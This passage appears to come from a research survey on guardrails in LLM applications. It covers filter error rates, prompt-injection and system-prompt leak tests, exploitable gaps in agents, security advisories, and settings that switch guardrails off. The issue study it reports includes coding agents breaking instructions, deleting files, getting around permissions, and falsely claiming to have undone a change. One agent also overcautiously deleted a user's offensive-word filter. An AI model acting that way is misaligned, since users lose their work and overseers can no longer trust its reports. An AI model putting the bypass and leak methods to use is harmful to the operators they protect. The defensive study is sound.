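| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 50 | 3,800 |

WildGuard made the fewest errors on this balanced test, but it might not be the best choice for the shop. Switching from Llama Guard 3 to WildGuard would catch about 24 more harmful messages and add about 8,300 false alarms, or about 350 for each extra harmful message caught. That could be worthwhile for threats against drivers, but probably not for rude remarks. WildGuard and Aegis may have had an advantage on the test, since each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

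Some applications instead ask a general-purpose model to judge text. The six fairly small, older models that Hu tested this way flagged 33% of harmless texts on average and missed 18% of harmful ones. The newer gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 19% of harmful ones. Small changes to the prompt also affected error rates. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of harmful prompts that Gemma-2-9B missed in one benchmark rose from 12% to 30%.

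Another large test gave much worse results. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guard models on 79,331 texts for *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Qwen3Guard caught 84% of the harmful texts, Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%.

Qwen3Guard's lead depends on Harsh and colleagues counting its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

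| How the program treats "controversial" | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As unsafe | 84% | 46% |
| As safe | 47% | 7% |

Two projects that use the same guard model can have very different filters, and the difference in their code could be as small as whether it tests for `verdict != "safe"` or `verdict == "unsafe"`.

The labels in this test are also questionable. All the safe texts and almost three-quarters of the harmful ones come from one dataset, which Harsh and colleagues labeled using toxicity scores from the Perspective API. The test therefore largely measures whether guard models' results match those of another automated filter. Llama Guard 4 flagged 81% of violent texts but only 12% of profane ones. Missing profanity is a serious failure for a children's app, but it may not matter to a developer who only wants to stop dangerous requests.

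ShieldGemma's results also depend on the type of harm, and its policy covers only four types. The 9-billion-parameter version missed half of the harmful texts in Hu's test. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), however, a 2-billion-parameter version blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 also blocked over 98% of the harmful questions, but 6.4% of the harmless ones.

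OpenAI's moderation endpoint also catches more harmful text in some categories than in others. Across eleven categories in *BELLS-O* (2026), it caught between 38% and 95% of harmful items, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught between 85% and 100%. If strict mode also counts "controversial" text as unsafe, Qwen3Guard probably flagged more harmless text too.

### Keyword lists

Error rates for keyword filters are harder to find, and most available figures don't come from chat messages. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a list of 6,178 biology terms for removing risky documents from a model's training data. The list caught 98% of the risky documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were risky, which implies that it also flagged 54% to 69% of the harmless ones. Chat messages are much shorter than scientific papers, so a harmless message has fewer chances to contain a listed term.

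A filter based on words can also miss harmful text. For *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues trained a simple classifier based only on which words and punctuation marks a prompt contains. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts, but missed 38% of attacks from the collections it was trained on and 60% of attacks from other collections.

Keyword choice largely determines which error is more common. *EGS* (2026) describes a list of 350 keywords for educational chatbots. Phrases such as "hate speech" and "commit crimes" scored as high-risk, but students also use them in legitimate questions, such as how free speech differs from hate speech. The developers therefore removed such phrases or gave them less weight, which reduces false alarms but may let more harmful messages through.

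### Filters that look for attacks

Some filters look for attempts to manipulate the model, which may contain nothing offensive. Zizzo and colleagues tested 15 defenses on 1,844 attack prompts and 9,543 harmless ones in February 2025. The false positive rates in this table are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 0.1% |
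| Llama Guard 2 | 73% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92% | 1.9% |
| Input check modelled on NeMo Guardrails | 85% | 36% |

OpenAI Moderation classifies harmful content and is the wrong tool for stopping prompt injection, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean that it is a bad filter. OpenAI has also replaced the version that Zizzo and colleagues tested. The check modelled on NeMo Guardrails used Vicuna-13B, an old and fairly weak model, so its false positive rate is weak evidence of how NeMo Guardrails would perform with a current model.

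The text that a program sends to its filter also affects the results. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) tested seven security tools and a baseline model on 379 attack prompts and 121 harmless ones. They sent each prompt first alone, then with an application's system prompt in front of it.

| Tool | Attacks caught: alone, with system prompt | Harmless prompts flagged: alone, with system prompt |
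|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 60%, 56% | 12%, 36% |
| Lakera Guard | 50%, 71% | 6%, 14% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36%, 48% | 7%, 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge (baseline) | 94%, 99% | 44%, 86% |

Adding the system prompt helped Lakera Guard catch more attacks, but it tripled LLM Guard's false alarms and slightly reduced its recall. A developer should therefore test a filter with exactly the text the application sends it.

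When Palit and Woods sent the prompts alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest accuracy (85%) but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Because 76% of the prompts were attacks, a filter that blocked everything would have been 76% accurate. In the shop's chat, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

For the same reason, high accuracy in another comparison is not very reassuring. In *Is It Responsible?*, dos Santos Neto, Kassab and colleagues (2025) tested LLM Guard, Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation on two datasets of toxic and offensive content. The filters were over 90% accurate on one dataset but did worse on other measures, and the researchers concluded that a chatbot using them could still show users toxic content.

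*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters detect many attacks that succeed against a model alone, but also flag some harmless text that contains sensitive words.

### Retrieved documents can change the verdict

If a program adds retrieved documents to the user's question and sends the combined text to its filter, even harmless passages can change the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The test added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions.

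On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. The passages changed 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them for the worse, so it newly missed roughly a fifth of the harmful questions.

The five models also judged replies to these questions, and adding the passages changed 8.4% of those verdicts. The researchers labeled 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

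Adding a single passage caused much of the problem, and adding more made little difference. Asking the models to reason more, or telling them about the added context, helped only slightly. Developers can avoid the problem for user messages by checking them before adding any documents. The documents need a separate check because they can contain planted instructions.

### Recognizing a known secret

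A filter has a much easier job if the program knows exactly what to look for. If the shop's system prompt contains a database password, an output check can be very simple:

```
if any(secret in reply for secret in SECRETS): block(reply)
else:                                          show(reply)
```

The program has the complete list of secrets and only needs to compare text. The shop also has no good reason to show a customer its database password. There is no complete list of harmful sentences, and the same sentence may be harmful in one conversation and harmless in another. For example, "Kill it" could be about a frozen program or a neighbor's dog.

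Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested an output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off. An LLM-based attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. Leak scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret revealed. In the table, a severe leak is one that scores 0.9 or more.

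| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Severe leak within 25 rounds |
| Screening the user's input | Severe leak in round 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Severe leak in round 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | Severe leak in round 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | Severe leak in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Severe leak in round 277 |
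| All defenses except the output filter | 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks |
| Output filter alone | No leaks |
| All defenses | No leaks |

The paper reports that the two configurations with the output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. It also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the count for each configuration.

The five single defenses that failed looked better in short tests. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, only 0.4% of attempts in the first 25 rounds caused a leak, and the worst leak scored 0.05. A developer who ran only those rounds might have concluded that the rules were enough to protect a password.

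The output filter's perfect record doesn't show that it stops all leaks, because Deep and colleagues used exact text matching both to block replies and to count leaks. A reply that passed the filter could therefore hardly count as a leak. They acknowledge that this method misses secrets in altered form, so the test shows only that the filter blocks exact copies. The test also doesn't show how many normal replies the filter would block, which matters because a system prompt contains ordinary phrases as well as secrets.

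The paper's results don't support its claim that only output filtering works. With the other defenses combined and no output filter, the worst leak scored 0.1, so none of the 5,000 attacks revealed even one secret. A longer or different campaign might have broken these defenses.

Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They have a clear commercial interest in recommending that AI systems that handle sensitive operations be kept from the public until tools like Swept AI's have verified their defenses. The argument for using code to check for known secrets doesn't depend on that interest. They also advise keeping secrets out of prompts, which is even safer because a model can't reveal a password it never receives.

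### Why a benchmark rate is not a field rate

A filter's error rates can vary widely with the texts it checks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% of those in a harder one. The same filter could therefore wrongly flag a much larger share of questions in a research assistant than in a homework helper.

A filter's categories may also not suit the application. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three filters on the same 258 conversations. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2% of the material and ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice. A mental-health app using Llama Guard 3 would have to turn this category off to avoid blocking a large part of its normal conversations.

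Replacing the built-in categories with an application's own policy doesn't always solve this. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard 4 the content policy of the social network Bluesky. The model raised fewer false alarms than with its built-in categories, but did worse than the general-purpose model it was based on.

Filters for harmful text can also miss many attacks on agents. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of instructions planted to hijack an agent. It wrongly blocked about 10% of harmless cases in both tests.

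Error rates also vary by language, though filters don't always miss more harmful text in languages other than English. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* that Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of harmful Russian requests and the largest Qwen3Guard missed 8%. They make a competing guard model and wrote the test themselves, but neither of these models is theirs. Tuteliq caught slightly more harmful messages in Ukrainian than in English, but also flagged more harmless ones.

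A test can also leave out the messages that matter most, or hide poor results on them in an average. In Tuzhykov's test, Tuteliq caught 95% of messages from people doing harm, but only 64% of reports from third parties about someone else being harmed. Tuzhykov sent these reports without the settings that Tuteliq offers for them, which a developer in a hurry might also leave out.

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) measured 73% precision and 69% recall for a pattern-based filter, using a small set of test cases that its authors wrote. They caution that the filter's performance on real traffic is unknown and that measuring it would require a separate sample.

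A public repository can't show how often a filter misses harmful text or blocks harmless text, because it holds no production logs. At best, it shows which filter the program uses, what the default threshold is and what text the program sends to the filter. Researchers can run the same filter on public test data, but they don't know what real users write or whether the operator has changed the threshold.

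Even with their logs, operators can't easily measure how many harmful messages a filter misses. The shop can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged messages, but only 10 of the 97,912 unflagged messages in the example are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average, so the shop would most likely find none and might conclude that the filter misses nothing. Reading the unflagged messages with the highest scores would probably turn up some misses sooner, but it wouldn't give the overall miss rate, because the filter may have given other harmful messages very low scores.

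## What happens when application checks fail?

A missing or weak check often causes no security damage, because the program never acts on the bad reply or another check stops it. Weng and colleagues tested this for the 1,697 gaps they had found in 40 open-source agents. They triggered 38 distinct faults in running code, then wrote patches that stopped every original exploit. Advisories and bug reports show which failures people notice in real use, but not how often failures happen.

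### From 1,697 gaps to 38 faults

For each gap, the researchers traced the model's output to the code that uses it. They called a gap technically exploitable if four things were true:

- The code has the defect.
- A real entry point leads to it.
- A bad value can come from an attacker or from the model's own mistake.
- The program acts on the value without checking it further.

They assumed that an attacker could control content the model reads, such as a web page, but not the program's code or settings. This assumption ruled out 1,407 gaps (83%).

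| Why the gap was ruled out | Gaps |
|---|---|
| It arises before the model replies | 716 |
| Another check or a working validator stops the bad value | 303 |
| The value never reaches security-relevant code | 137 |
| The only effect is a failed run or lower quality | 132 |
| The code is dead or needs a non-default setting | 84 |
| The defect is in a parsing or retry layer that all outputs share | 30 |
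| One of the four conditions fails | 5 |

The 716 gaps in the first row may still be harmful. An incomplete prompt can make a bad reply more likely, even though other code decides what happens to that reply.

Many of the remaining 290 gaps play no part in an attack. Suppose the shop's support chat runs any refund tool that the model names, and also accepts refund requests without a stated reason. Both gaps affect the same exploitable output, but requiring a reason wouldn't stop an attacker. Weng and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the code enforced each missing rule. Enforcing the rule would stop the attack for 48 gaps and narrow it for 66, so 114 gaps contribute to an attack.

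| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaps | 1,697 |
| Technically exploitable gaps | 290 |
| Gaps where the missing rule lies on the path to harm | 114 |
| Mechanisms behind those gaps | 60 |
| Mechanisms that triggered | 38 |
| Triggered mechanisms that a patch blocked completely | 23 |

A mechanism is a group of gaps that one fix would close, so dividing the last three rows by the first three doesn't give a meaningful rate. The 38 mechanisms that triggered cover 68 gaps, or 4% of the total, in 19 of the 40 systems. Of the 60 mechanisms, 30 were high or critical on a standard severity scale.

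Some kinds of gap are much more likely than others to matter:

| Kind of gap | Gaps | On the path to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent check | 101 | 23 (23%) |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | 23 (17%) |
| Unchecked content | 253 | 20 (8%) |
| Partial format check | 249 | 11 (4%) |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 1 (1%) |

The fail-open category includes harmless defaults, and the screening excluded Gemini CLI's policy check, which is off by default. This may explain why the category's figure is low, even though failing open sounds like the most dangerous habit on the list. Developers with limited time should probably start by rejecting tools the program never offered and checking that existing checks cover every route.

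### Would a real model cause the failure?

The researchers first passed the bad value to each program's code without a model, to see whether the program's default defenses would stop it. They then tested whether a model would produce such a value. For each of the 58 mechanisms that depend on a model's reply, they tried up to ten versions of a request, stopped at the first that worked, and ran it five more times. Of the 58, 36 triggered. The other two of the 38 needed no model reply.

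Some failures happened without an attacker. JARVIS sometimes prompts the model to choose from an empty list of tools. In all five runs, the model made up an identifier that happened to exist in the full catalog, so JARVIS accepted a tool that wasn't on the list.

In Codewhale, the model refused to help, but its explanation mentioned the marker that triggers code execution. Codewhale then ran two fragments of the explanation as Python. Only one of ten attempts triggered this fault, and the attacker's own code never ran.

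For 15 of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, the model or a safety layer at the provider declined to produce the bad value. The application was safe in those tests because of something outside its code, so an operator who switched to another model could lose that protection without changing the program. For three others, the model didn't make the necessary mistake, and the researchers couldn't finish testing the remaining four.

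All the tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, instead of each system's default. A different model might decline more or fewer of the requests. Trying several versions and stopping at the first success shows only that a failure is possible, so 38 out of 60 isn't the chance that an attack would succeed.

### A denial that the program ignores

Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a policy engine that checks proposed actions. In the test, the engine correctly denied a click, but the code that performs clicks never read this decision, so the click went ahead in four of five runs. In the fifth, the click failed because the link led to another domain and was flagged, so it was prevented by luck or the model's caution rather than by the policy engine.

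A test of the engine alone would pass because the engine returned the correct decision. A developer could catch the fault with a test that makes the engine deny an action and then checks that the browser did not perform it.

Weng and colleagues analyzed one specific version of each system. They privately reported all 38 mechanisms to the maintainers, along with patches, so Skyvern's current code may differ.

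### How well did the patches work?

For each mechanism that triggered, the researchers wrote the smallest patch they could to enforce the missing rule. They then repeated the original exploit and tried one variation of it. The patches stopped the original in all 38 cases and the variation in 35.

Twenty-three mechanisms were judged completely blocked, with no known variation or parallel route left. The other 15 still had some risk. Some would need a judgment about meaning that a fixed pattern can't make. Others depend on a sandbox that runs inside the program and has no hard boundary, as in Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. A few need infrastructure that a patch can't add.

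These results suggest that many of the faults are easy to fix, although the patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. The researchers wrote each patch knowing the exploit it had to stop, while a real attacker could keep looking for another way in. The patches may also have broken something else, because existing unit tests could run offline for only 19 of the patched mechanisms. Those tests all passed.

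Three patches only labeled untrusted text in the prompt and enforced nothing in code. One label removed the harmful effect, and another made no difference. In the third case, the model hadn't misbehaved even without the label.

### What security advisories record

A security advisory is a public notice that names a vulnerable package, the affected versions and the fixed version, if there is one. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, covering 133 packages.

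Advisories have no field for whether an LLM is involved, so the researchers sorted the packages by hand. They judged that 35 of the 295 advisories affect software with little or no connection to LLMs. The rest cover applications as well as libraries and servers for running models.

The most common weakness was code injection, which appeared 24 times, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, which appeared 22 times each. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding error specific to LLMs.

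They then labeled a random sample of 100 of the 260 LLM-related advisories using a list of ten LLM risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. An advisory could have several labels.

| Risk | Advisories, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain (compromised or vulnerable components) | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much freedom to act) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
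| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper handling of model output | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in document search | 1 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Seven published advisories combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, though most advisories describe other problems. The call-site study tested the same sequence, in which planted text steers the model, the program doesn't check the reply properly, and the program then acts on it.

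### How long do vulnerabilities last?

*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, examines 50 advisories published up to June 2025. It covers the 89 popular applications from the earlier study of logins and logs, and three frameworks that such applications use to run models. Only ten of the applications had any advisories, 21 in total. The frameworks had 29, including 18 for vLLM.

The applications mostly had ordinary web vulnerabilities. The most common type, reported in six of the 21 advisories, lets an attacker make the server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. Only three advisories reported vulnerabilities that directly affected the LLM or its data, by exposing an access token, an API key or users' chats. All three resulted from missing or weak access controls.

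Publication dates don't show when a vulnerability began, so the researchers estimated how long each one lasted from release dates:

```
time to fix = release date of fixed version - release date of affected version
```

If an advisory said only that all versions before the fix were affected, they counted from the project's first release.

| | Mean | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 234 days | 41 days | 819 days |
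| Frameworks | 504 days | 399 days | 2,340 days |

For applications, the mean is much higher than the median because a few vulnerabilities lasted for years. The longest time for frameworks must come from Amazon's sagemaker-python-sdk, since the other two frameworks were little more than two years old. Without that value, the frameworks' mean would fall to about 436 days.

"Time to fix" is a misleading name for this measure. If a vulnerability went unnoticed for two years and was fixed the day after someone reported it, the formula would still give two years. Counting from the first release also makes some times too long. Release dates can be wrong too. For one vulnerability, the fixed version seemed to come out 107 days before the affected one, so the researchers excluded it.

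Gomez-Rangel and colleagues contrast their results with an average patch delay of 40 days in other open-source projects, but they also cite averages of about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL. These averages vary so widely that the comparison is weak evidence of whether LLM projects are slower to patch.

The paper counts four vulnerabilities as unpatched, but its tables are inconsistent about which ones. One table lists the exposed access token as fixed, while the text discusses it as unfixed.

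### More searching produces more advisories

The number of advisories depends heavily on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories against OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Shifat and colleagues found fewer for 133 packages in a year. OpenClaw had become popular very quickly, and a coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories.

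Even for one project, the total depends on the counting rules. *ASTELD* (2026) reports just over 100 advisories from public trackers in OpenClaw's first months of popularity, and mentions larger tallies by security vendors.

The OpenClaw advisories show guardrails failing. Of the 470 advisories, 77 concern the part that decides which commands may run and 39 concern the boundary of OpenClaw's sandbox, together about a quarter of the total. OpenClaw didn't enforce the sandbox's isolation itself, so the strength of that isolation depended on how the operator had configured the container software.

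A project may have no advisories because it is secure or because nobody has checked it. One research team, Weng and colleagues, reported 38 mechanisms, which could lead to almost as many advisories as *Security in the Wild* found in total. *SoK* (2026) found that about 2,600 of 304,028 public vulnerability records since 2018, under 1%, credit an LLM-based system with the discovery. But if AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find, advisories could multiply without software becoming any less safe.

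### What users complain about

Issues are public reports that users file in a project's repository. They include failures that would never get an advisory, such as an agent deleting the wrong files with no attacker involved.

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures and selected 789. People then read these and confirmed 547. The study defines safety failures as unintended harm during ordinary work, which excludes deliberate attacks.

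| Failure | Issues, of 547 |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction or limit | 221 (40%) |
| It destroyed data, code or files | 134 (24%) |
| It got around an access control or permission | 100 (18%) |
| It claimed to have done something it hadn't | 86 (16%) |

An issue could belong to several categories. The first row shows what can happen when a rule exists only in the prompt. In one case, a user told the agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change.

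Overly cautious models also caused problems in 15 issues. One developer was writing a filter for offensive usernames, which needed a list of offensive words. According to the developer's report, Claude Code flagged the words and deleted the code, even though the developer had answered "no" when asked for permission. The model's safety training caused a false alarm, which led to a deletion that the approval prompt failed to stop.

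Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical in severity. People are more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy edit, so serious failures may make up a smaller share of all agent failures. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the reports, but they may also account for much of what people ask agents to do, so it isn't clear how much the risk varies by task.

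It is also often unclear whether the model or the program around it failed. In a sample of 15 issues, the researchers attributed nine failures to the model and six to the program. The reports end in January 2026, so they mostly concern models that providers have since replaced.

Security labels on issues also need checking. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) starts with 358 issues labeled as security-related in OpenClaw's repository and keeps only the 180 that describe a concrete concern. It treats even these as reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

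### Why these numbers don't give a failure rate

Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from advisories and issues because these don't record how many times people used the software. The 547 confirmed failures are 3.3% of the issues collected, but most successful sessions don't lead to an issue, so this isn't the percentage of sessions that fail.

A rise in the number of failures doesn't necessarily mean that each user faces more risk. Failure labels in Al Hasan and Biswas's data rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, but if twice as many people used the tools in July, the risk to each user stayed about the same.

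Harmful text that gets past a moderation filter is even harder to find in these sources. An advisory normally tells users which version to install, but no new version can guarantee that a filter will never miss a threat or an insult. Users who wanted the harmful text have little reason to report it, and someone harmed by it may not know which application produced it. None of the three advisory studies has a category for moderation misses. None of the 100 sampled advisories concerns misinformation, which fits this explanation, and Shifat and colleagues suggest that this absence may reflect what people report.

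Session logs are more promising because they also record uses in which nothing went wrong. For *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer searched 74 Claude Code session transcripts from September and October 2026 to count how often guardrails were triggered. The developer also kept a list of 118 agent failures, but it covers a longer period, so dividing 118 by 74 wouldn't give a valid failure rate. An operator with complete logs could match failures to sessions, but someone would still have to find the failures that no guardrail caught.

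## How often are guardrails switched off or changed?

Nobody seems to have measured how often developers and operators switch guardrails off. Official documentation shows which guardrails are on by default and who can change them, and commit histories show how developers edit prompts and checks. But the settings on live servers are mostly private.

### Who can change the default?

An opt-out guardrail runs unless someone turns it off. OpenAI's moderation is opt-in and runs only when the application requests it, so anyone who can edit the application's code can remove the check by deleting a few lines.

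The adjustable filters in Google's Gemini API are now opt-in too. In each request, developers can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, from blocking only content with a high probability of harm to blocking anything above the lowest probability level.

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure's filters by default block violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above, in both prompts and replies. Every customer can raise or lower the threshold, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or to have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft isn't currently accepting new ones.

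Changing guardrails in Microsoft's newer portal also requires the Foundry Account Owner role or higher, which many developers won't have. However, a developer can select an existing custom filter for a single call by adding the `x-policy-id` header, which overrides the filter the account owner assigned to the model.

Microsoft also seems to have reversed the descriptions of two filter settings in its newer guide. It describes "Low" as "least restrictive" and "High" as "most restrictive", although "Low" flags everything from low severity upward and "High" flags only the worst content. An administrator who relied on these descriptions could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it.

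In coding agents, the user usually controls the approval prompts. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, which anyone can start with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, skips nearly all prompts and safety checks, though deny rules still apply. A milder mode, `acceptEdits`, lets the agent edit files without asking. It also lets the agent run `rm` and other common file commands inside the working folder, which users might not expect from the mode's name.

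| Guardrail | Default in December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's adjustable filters | Off | The application's developers, in each request |
| OpenAI moderation | Off until the application requests it | The application's developers |
| Azure's harm filters | On, at medium severity | Account owners can change the threshold, but Microsoft must approve turning them off |
| Claude Code's approvals | A second model reviews actions that need review | The user, within limits that an administrator can set |

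Claude Code's default is auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. In this mode, users can change what the agent may do by telling it. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user allows them again. But the classifier rereads the conversation for every check, so the block can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a guarantee.

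The agent itself might also try to remove a guardrail. By default, the classifier blocks attempts to launch another agent without approvals or a sandbox, disable automated checks on a project, or delete tests that protect security features.

### Defaults that change without a safety commit

A provider can change a default while the application's safety code stays the same. Three versions of Google's documentation give different defaults for a program that sets no threshold:

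| Version of the documentation | What Gemini's adjustable filters block by default |
|---|---|
| Google, early version | Harm of medium or high probability, in all categories |
| Google, later version | Nothing for newer stable models, medium or high probability for others (with exceptions for election-related content) |
| Google, current version | Nothing |

On Google Cloud, the adjustable safety filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. An application that never set a threshold could have lost these filters when its developers switched to a newer model. The commit would include a new model name but no change to any safety setting.

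Azure's default for detecting jailbreaks has changed from off to on. It was off in *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, an earlier version of Microsoft's current guide. Detection of instructions planted in documents is still off by default.

Claude Code's default has changed quickly. The program asked before every file write and shell command by default when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. It first became the default on some plans, and since version 2.1.283 it has been the default on all plans for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

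For the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) checked version 2.1.246 on 26 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, so the switch to all plans came between those dates. In the roughly twelve weeks between the handbook's two editions, Anthropic added 41 pages to the product's documentation and removed 29. A study that describes the default without giving a version and a date could be wrong within weeks.

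It isn't clear whether this change made users less safe. Anthropic presents auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping all approvals, but warns that it doesn't guarantee safety. The classifier is probably safer for someone who used to approve every request without reading it, but may be less safe for someone who read each one.

Other coding agents start from different defaults. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes OpenCode as allowing actions inside the project by default but asking before it leaves the project folder, reads `.env` files or continues what looks like an endless loop. OpenCode's code also contains a second permission engine that denies actions by default, so anyone reading the code has to check which engine runs.

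### Reasons to switch a guardrail off

Many people who loosen a filter have a good reason. The video-translation tool pyvideotrans sets Gemini's filters to "Block None", the most lenient level, because otherwise translation and speech recognition can fail with a safety error. A translator doesn't choose what the people in a video say, and a filter that blocks an insult leaves a gap in the subtitles. pyvideotrans' *Gemini Safety Filtering* warns that Gemini may still block some content.

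Fiction can need looser settings too, and Google gives video-game dialogue as an example. In medicine, a filter blocked phrases that clinicians needed in transcripts, and an answer on Microsoft Q&A advised the organization to apply for modified filters and to supply risk assessments, access controls and plans for audit logs.

Microsoft's Copilot chat product has a narrower switch. Users can turn off harmful-content protection within a conversation, for instance to summarize offensive material, but only if their administrator has enabled it. This seems better than a permanent setting, because someone who needs to analyze one hateful document can keep the filter on for all their other work.

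Researchers switch off guardrails to see what the rest of a system does. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a file of written rules restrains four coding agents, and turned off their permission prompts so that the prompts wouldn't affect the results. Another guardrail, a gate, should have been off in some runs, but an error in the experiment's script left it on in every run at three of the boundaries. Dhuri therefore couldn't test whether the rules file changes what an agent does at those boundaries.

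*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested Codex and Claude Code with permission to take any action by default. The lab tests exposed them to malicious files and a hostile tool server. Gore calls these permissions a realistic starting point for organizations that haven't added security controls, but gives no figures on how many organizations work this way.

Turning off prompts is also reasonable if something else contains the agent. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) includes Claude Code settings for a social-science experiment. Shortened, they look like this:

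```
"defaultMode": "acceptEdits",
"allow": ["Bash(*)", "Write(*)", "Read(*)"],
"deny":  ["WebSearch", "WebFetch", "Bash(curl:*)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"],
"sandbox": {"enabled": true, "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": true}
```

`Bash(*)` approves every shell command in advance. The later lines reduce the risk by banning web tools, protecting the user's login keys and turning on a sandbox. The ban on `curl` wouldn't stop a Python script from contacting a website, but sandboxed commands in current versions of Claude Code have no network access by default.

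### Counting off switches in public code

No published study seems to count the public repositories that turn off Gemini's filters, skip approvals in coding agents or select a weaker Azure filter. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers skip permission checks but does not say how many.

The nearest figure comes from *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, which found that under 1% of the 6,145 agent configuration files it examined declare any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. A file without limits leaves the program's defaults in place, so its absence of limits doesn't show that a guardrail was switched off. The parser was also fragile and found only 31 real cases, and some of the file formats have no syntax for permissions.

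A search for the switches themselves would be easy to run but hard to interpret.

| Text in a repository | Why it may not describe the running program |
|---|---|
| `BLOCK_NONE` | Current Gemini models don't apply the adjustable filters by default, so this may change nothing |
| `"defaultMode": "bypassPermissions"` in `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code ignores this value in a project's own settings and starts by asking the user |
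| `"Bash(*)"` in a list of allowed tools | Auto mode drops this rule, and a sandbox may limit the commands |
| `x-policy-id` | The header names an Azure filter whose settings are in a cloud account, and the filter may be stricter than the default |
| `OPENAI_MODERATION=false` | This may be an example value that the operator replaces |

The second row reflects a deliberate protection, which prevents a stranger's published project from switching off approvals for everyone who opens it. Users can still set the mode in their personal settings, but they rarely publish those. A search therefore finds repositories where this setting has no effect and misses the personal settings where it works.

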